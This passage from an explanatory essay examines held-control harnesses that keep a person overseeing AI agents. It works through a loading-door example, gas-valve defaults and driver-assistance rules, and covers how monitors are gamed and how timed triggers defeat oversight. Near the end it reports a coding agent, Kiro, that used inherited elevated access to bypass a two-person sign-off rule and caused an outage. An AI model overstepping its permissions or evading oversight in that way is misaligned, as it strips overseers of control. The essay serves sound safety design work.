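A trigger is fresh if it is recent enough that what it reports is still true. The camera checks the bay every 10 seconds, so the harness might reject any detection more than 15 seconds old. It must also reject any detection from before the manager pressed the control. Otherwise, a report from 06:29 could open the door the instant she gripped the control. DGUV found this fault in robots with a command already waiting. Ignoring the old report causes only a short delay, because if the van is still there, the camera will detect it again at the next check.

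What the manager saw covers only one opening of door 2. It doesn't cover opening door 3, opening door 2 again, or leaving it up all morning. If the agent reads the delivery note and proposes to unlock the cold store as well, the harness blocks this, even if the idea is sensible.

She must hold the control continuously from when she first presses it until the door has finished moving. If she lets go and presses again, the harness requires a new request, as it did for the deletion job, partly because a colleague may have picked up the control without reading the screen. A lapsed lease counts as letting go, and the usual release delay applies.

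Just before the motor starts, the harness checks the facts the permission depends on, such as whether the van is still in the bay and whether anyone is standing under the door. A recent trigger isn't enough, because an image taken five seconds ago can't show that the bakery cancelled the order last night. Shajari similarly distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the present situation. For example, tests of a trading agent in calm markets remain valid after a crash, but they no longer justify letting it trade alone.

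For stored records, this check can be exact. Each permit in Fatmi's system carries the policy version and a fingerprint of the state under which the software issued it. None of 50,000 attempts to use a permit under an outdated policy succeeded. A camera image changes whenever the light does, so its fingerprint would never match, and the designer has to list the conditions that matter instead. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a set of driver-assistance rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), does this for cars. Even after the driver has confirmed a lane change, the car may not begin it unless the reason for it still exists, the path is clear and the car can regain stable control in the new lane.

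### Arming before the event, or asking after it

The manager can arm the agent by pressing the control before the van arrives, so that the agent may respond when it does. Alternatively, the agent can detect the van and then ask her to press the control. Both methods can satisfy the rule, but they give her different information and fail in different ways.

| | Arming: hold, then event | Asking: event, then hold |
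|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | What kind of action may follow, but not whether or when | Which action the agent proposes, and on what evidence |
| Delay after the trigger | Usually under a second | The time to reach her and for her to read and decide, perhaps several minutes |
| Typical error | A false trigger opens the door before she can react | She accepts the agent's misreading, or the scene changes while she decides |

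Arming is worthwhile only when the agent can respond faster or more skilfully than the person holding the control. This is often true of a robot arm or a car in traffic, but hardly true of a loading door, because a manager standing in the bay with the control could open the door herself. The door is a useful example because its numbers are simple, but anyone designing a real one should first ask what the agent adds.

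The request gives her a specific proposal to judge, but her hold adds little except delay if she sees only the agent's image. It should also include something the camera didn't supply, such as the delivery schedule or a view from a different angle. Once she presses, the harness should take a new reading, because the one in the request may be several minutes old.

A sensed trigger and a held control can also work together. The agent messages the manager that a van may have arrived, and she walks to the bay and arms the control there only after seeing the van herself. Sending the message is harmless, so the agent needs only low confidence to send it.

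### Ten minutes a day

The camera in the loading-door example produced about 5.8 false triggers a day. If the manager arms the control for only 10 minutes a day, 60 of the day's 5,760 checks fall within the hold, so

*expected false openings = 0.001 × 60 = 0.06 a day*

That is about one false opening every 17 days instead of nearly six a day, with the same camera and the same model.

The hold also reduces correct openings unless she times it well. If the delivery could come at any moment of the 16 hours, it has only a 1% chance of falling within her ten minutes. Correct openings would then fall from 0.95 a day to about 0.01, and the share of openings that are correct would stay at 14%. If the driver calls from the end of the road and she holds the control until the van is in the bay, correct openings stay at 0.95 a day and the share rises to 94%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on her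 having information that the camera doesn't provide, such as the driver's call.

The figure of 0.06 also depends on false triggers being no more likely during the hold than at other times. They may be more likely even without an attacker, because she holds the control early in the morning, when the sun is low and other firms' vans are turning in the yard. If the false rate in those ten minutes is ten times the daily average, the expected number of false openings is 0.6 a day, or more than one every two days.

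The assumption fails when someone can time the trigger to match the hold. A thief who parks a similar van in the bay at a random time has about a 1% chance of coinciding with the hold. A thief who can see the manager through the window, or who knows that she always arms the door at 06:30, can match it every time. The hundredfold reduction therefore protects only against accidents and attackers who don't know when she holds the control.

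The thief must still act while someone is holding the control. If she is watching the bay directly, she may notice that the driver is a stranger and let go, but she loses that advantage if she is in an office watching the camera's picture. A firm can make the theft harder to time by keeping any "armed" light out of sight of the street. It can also require the driver to enter a one-time code, so that a van that looks right is not enough to set off the trigger.

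With asking, the assumption never holds, because every false trigger produces a request and her judgement is the only filter. To keep false openings down to 0.06 a day, she would have to refuse about 99% of the false requests. The volunteers who judged agents' requests using Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen refused about 76% of the forbidden ones, and Anthropic's testers refused a far smaller share. At 76%, the door would still open wrongly about 1.4 times a day. Those tasks differed from hers, and a van is easier to judge than a shell command, but 99% is a lot to expect of someone who receives six false requests for every real one.

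### When nobody is holding

Most triggers will arrive while nobody is holding the control. The harness can then do one of four things.

The harness can discard the trigger. This works well for conditions that persist, such as a van waiting in a bay, because the sensor will report them again. It works less well for single events. If an agent discards the only email that announces a price rise, no later check will detect the price rise.

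The harness can queue the proposal with an expiry time. A proposal made at midnight to pay an invoice might stay open until the next afternoon, while one to open the door for a van might expire after ten minutes. When the manager picks up the control, the harness shows her what is waiting and checks each item again. An item that fails the check should not keep any part of its old approval. In Shajari's design, an action rejected because conditions have changed must be fully authorised again before it can run, though the tests covered only a simulated trading system. Without expiry times, the manager would start each morning with requests for vans that left hours ago, and she might clear the list without reading it.

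The agent can also prepare while it waits, for example by looking up the delivery, switching on the light in the bay, messaging the driver that someone is coming, and getting the request ready for the manager. The harness should allow only steps that would do no harm if the manager never came. It isn't always obvious that a step fails this test. For instance, telling the driver "the manager will be there at 06:40" also tells a thief when the door can open.

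The fourth option is to act without a human. For most high-impact actions this would defeat the purpose of the control, but sometimes waiting is more dangerous than acting.

### When inaction is the hazard

Suppose an agent reads a gas detector in a boiler room and can close the supply valve. If it waits ten minutes for somebody to hold a button, the room may fill with gas. The earlier comparison between a false alarm and a miss applies here too, so the harness should let it act without a person when

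*chance of a leak × harm from waiting > chance of no leak × cost of a needless shut-off*

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five of the detector's alarms is a real leak, a ten-minute wait during a real leak does €50,000 of harm on average, and a needless shut-off costs €500 in lost heating and an engineer's visit. The expected harm from waiting is then €10,000 per alarm (one fifth of €50,000), and the expected cost of closing the valve needlessly is €400 (four fifths of €500). The valve should therefore close at once, even though four out of five closures will be unnecessary.

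The conclusion for the loading door is the opposite, because its triggers are right 14% of the time but would have to be right 98% of the time at the costs assumed earlier.

The comparison can go wrong if the designer assumes that closing the valve is harmless. The same pipe may feed a hospital's heating or a furnace that cracks when it cools too fast, and then the right-hand side is much larger. The comparison also changes if a person can respond quickly. If a guard in the next room answers within five seconds, waiting does less harm, and asking the guard may be better than closing the valve four times unnecessarily.

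A default should cover one fixed action, such as closing the gas valve, and a simple circuit should carry it out so that it still works if the model is offline. A default to "make the building safe" would let the agent choose almost anything in an emergency, when its readings are least reliable. Turning the gas back on carries a different risk, because burners may have gone out in the meantime, so it should require a person to look at the room and then hold the control.

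Cars already work this way. Under UNECE's regulation, driver assistance may not suppress emergency braking in progress. If emergency braking stops the car, the assistance may not move it again until the driver gives an input.

An attacker can exploit a default too, for example by spraying an aerosol at the gas detector until the boiler stops. This is a nuisance, but the detector can only close the gas valve, not open it. Defaults that open things are riskier. If every door unlocks when the smoke alarm sounds, a thief can get in by setting off the alarm with smoke. Emergency exits usually avoid this by letting people out freely while staying locked from the outside.

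### Cars that need an engaged driver

Driver assistance is the closest precedent for the combined rule. A car with Level 2 assistance steers, brakes and accelerates in response to what it senses, while the driver remains responsible and must stay engaged. The driver doesn't command each movement of the wheel, but the car should not keep driving itself for long unsupervised.

Under UNECE's regulation, in force since September 2024, a manoeuvre such as a lane change can begin in three ways. The driver can command it. The car can propose it and wait for the driver to confirm (asking). Or the car can begin it after giving notice, if possible at least three seconds ahead, while the driver merely stays engaged (arming). In all three cases, the car may not begin the manoeuvre if it detects that the driver is disengaged, if it is already giving a disengagement warning, or if it detects a risk of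 collision along its path.

The car treats a driver as disengaged if their hands are off the wheel or they aren't looking at anything relevant to driving (the dashboard doesn't count). It must then respond within set times, which add up as follows at speeds above 10 km/h.

| Latest time for | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 5 s (10 s if the eyes are on the road) | 5 s |
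| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 15 s (20 s) | 8 s |
| Order to take direct control | No separate time | 13 s |
| Start of an automatic safe stop | 25 s (30 s) | 18 s |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. This is a very long release delay compared with a robot's enabling switch, but stopping abruptly whenever the driver glanced at a passenger would cause collisions. The regulation handles this by letting the car keep its lane during the warnings but not start a new manoeuvre. If the car temporarily can't monitor the driver's eyes, it may keep driving but may not leave its lane. A harness could similarly let an agent finish a harmless job after a lapse in the hold but block it from starting anything hard to undo.

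How well the checks work depends on what they measure. Some cars sense touch on the wheel and others follow the driver's eyes or head with a camera. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied Tesla's Autopilot when it relied on a sensor for turning force, which registered a driver's hands as off the wheel if the driver held it perfectly still. They recorded 14 people who had never used such a system as each drove a Tesla for a month.

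The drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. That is a false alarm roughly every six miles. Drivers could clear a warning by nudging the wheel, and usually did so within about three seconds.

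Over the month, the drivers learned the system's timing and found what Mueller and colleagues called "windows of opportunity" between the checks. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first warnings rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. In the seconds around each warning, the drivers looked away from the road more, took both hands off the wheel more and did other things more often. They also let go again sooner and sooner after the warning stopped. If Tesla had counted only escalations, the drivers would have seemed to be getting safer.

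Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, in which the car slows down and Autopilot stays unavailable for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The sample is too small to show how common such drivers are, and the cars ran software from 2021 and 2022 that did not yet use the cabin camera for monitoring. Still, the result closely resembles what happened with Sifa on the railways, where drivers learned to release the pedal in rhythm. It also fits Wang and colleagues' collection of 695 incidents with AI agents, which includes cases where supervision lapsed while the system was still performing as expected.

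IIHS describes a second study, of 29 volunteers with a Volvo whose driving assistance required hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the assistance on than when driving unaided. Drivers with the most recent software were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the assistance. Drivers choose when to switch it on and may prefer quiet stretches of road, so the assistance may not have caused all the extra distraction.

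The drivers in these studies responded quickly to warnings, which Mueller and colleagues take as evidence that better safeguards could teach better habits. But people learn to do what the check measures. If a held control required a fingerprint every 30 seconds, its users would probably learn to give one on schedule while reading something else. Irregular intervals would make this harder but interrupt users more.

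### When the eyes are the only check

Drivers can't fool eye-tracking cameras by nudging the wheel, and some manufacturers now let drivers take their hands off it. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a March 2026 report from the US National Transportation Safety Board, covers two crashes in Texas and Pennsylvania. In each, a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. Three people died. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer around the stopped vehicles, and the driver monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road.

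The Board found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. One of the drivers was drunk and using a phone, and Ford pointed to the alcohol in its reply. Two crashes are also too few to show how often the monitoring fails. But drunk drivers are among the people an engagement check most needs to catch, and they can look straight ahead. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, writes that the Board also criticized Ford for letting drivers using BlueCruise turn off automatic emergency braking, the one protection that acts by default.

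Checking the context again can also fail, especially if the check uses the same sensor as the trigger. US regulators are investigating more than 3.2 million Teslas over a feature that should warn drivers when fog or glare impairs the cameras. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article from CarComplaints.com, says the regulators have evidence that the feature can fail to detect the problem or warn too late. The investigation isn't finished, but the difficulty is general, because a camera with an obscured view may be unable to detect that its view is obscured. For the loading door, this is another reason to include the pressure plate, or a beam across the doorway, in the last check.

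### What regulators have changed

In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed new rules for driver assistance. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that they let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may go hands-free on motorways but must keep their hands on the wheel on other roads. The UN's vehicle forum adopted this series of amendments in June, according to *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), from the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

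Regulators have moved from asking towards arming, in the terms used for the loading door. The driver no longer has to approve each lane change and only has to be watching when it happens. ETSC objects that looking ahead doesn't show that a driver is ready to act, because the driver may be thinking about something else. The 2024 regulation itself states that current monitoring can't directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged.

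China's delegate asked the working party whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's delegate asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the task force's chair replied that each new series adds uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the last. The reply did not address whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway also warned that combining hands-off driving with manoeuvres started by the car may bring assistance too close to full automation, though it welcomed the amendments' stricter driver monitoring.

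Other adopted or proposed changes tighten some requirements and loosen others. The forum has adopted a separate regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026), for systems that warn drivers who look away for too long. An April draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would let cars travel at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The working party amended that draft in May and asked for a vote in November 2026. In the United States, the Safety Board can only recommend changes. NTSB (2026) listed insufficient federal oversight of partial automation among the problems it found, and asked for performance standards and better detection of distraction.

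### What it costs to keep a person in the loop

Arming for ten minutes a day takes the manager about 42 hours over 250 working days. Asking would take longer with this camera, even though she would hold the control only after it reported a van. She would receive 6.7 requests a day, most of them false alarms, and if each took two minutes to read, check and answer, she would spend over 13 minutes a day on them. The driver would also have to wait for her answer. Improving the camera therefore saves more time with asking than with arming.

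Covering all 16 hours by arming would take two people working eight-hour shifts. No firm would pay for that to open one door, and nobody could stay attentive for so long. A driver is steering, or at least has the road in view, and will be hurt in a crash. A manager holding a button for a door has less to do and less at stake, so her attention may well drift sooner than that of the drivers in the Autopilot study.

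A firm might try to save labour by letting one person hold a single control for several agents. If the manager arms ten doors at once, the expected number of false openings rises from 0.06 to 0.6 a day, and she can't watch ten bays. Releasing the control also stops all ten doors, including any that are opening correctly, which gives her a reason to hesitate. With ten separate controls, she could hold only one or two at a time, a useful limit because it roughly matches the number of bays she can watch.

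Permissions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Many secure warehouses have a lobby with an inner and an outer door that must never be open at once. If a different agent controls each door, both agents can act within what the manager saw and still leave a clear path from the street to the stock. The last check therefore has to cover the state of both doors, not only the one about to move.

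Several agents may also ask about the same event. If two cameras report one van, the manager should receive one request. Similarly, in a test of Fatmi's software, 500 requests waiting for a decision on one action all received the same answer, half of them within 2.1 milliseconds of the approval. The harness must check that the requests concern the same event, so that one approval doesn't open two doors for two different vans.

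The person holding the control will eventually go home and may need to hand over to someone else. Wang and colleagues separate incidents in which nobody intervened in time from those in which an intervention or a handover went wrong. In the simplest handover, the manager lets go and her colleague starts again with a new request. This satisfies the rule, and for a door the gap between the two holds doesn't matter.

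If the job can't pause, the manager's and colleague's holds have to overlap. The colleague reads the same screen, along with what has happened since the hold began, and presses a second control. While both are holding, a release by either stops the job. The manager then presses "hand over", and after that only the colleague's hold counts. If the harness accepted either hold as enough, it would have the same flaw as the Waterfall train, where a false signal from either the pedal or the handle was enough to keep the train running.

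The colleague must have the authority to permit the job, and the harness should check for that authority instead of passing on the manager's. Wang and colleagues describe how Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours. The colleague also needs to know whatever the manager knows that the screen doesn't show. If the bakery phoned her at six to cancel and she leaves at half past without telling him, he will hold the button for a van that is no longer needed.
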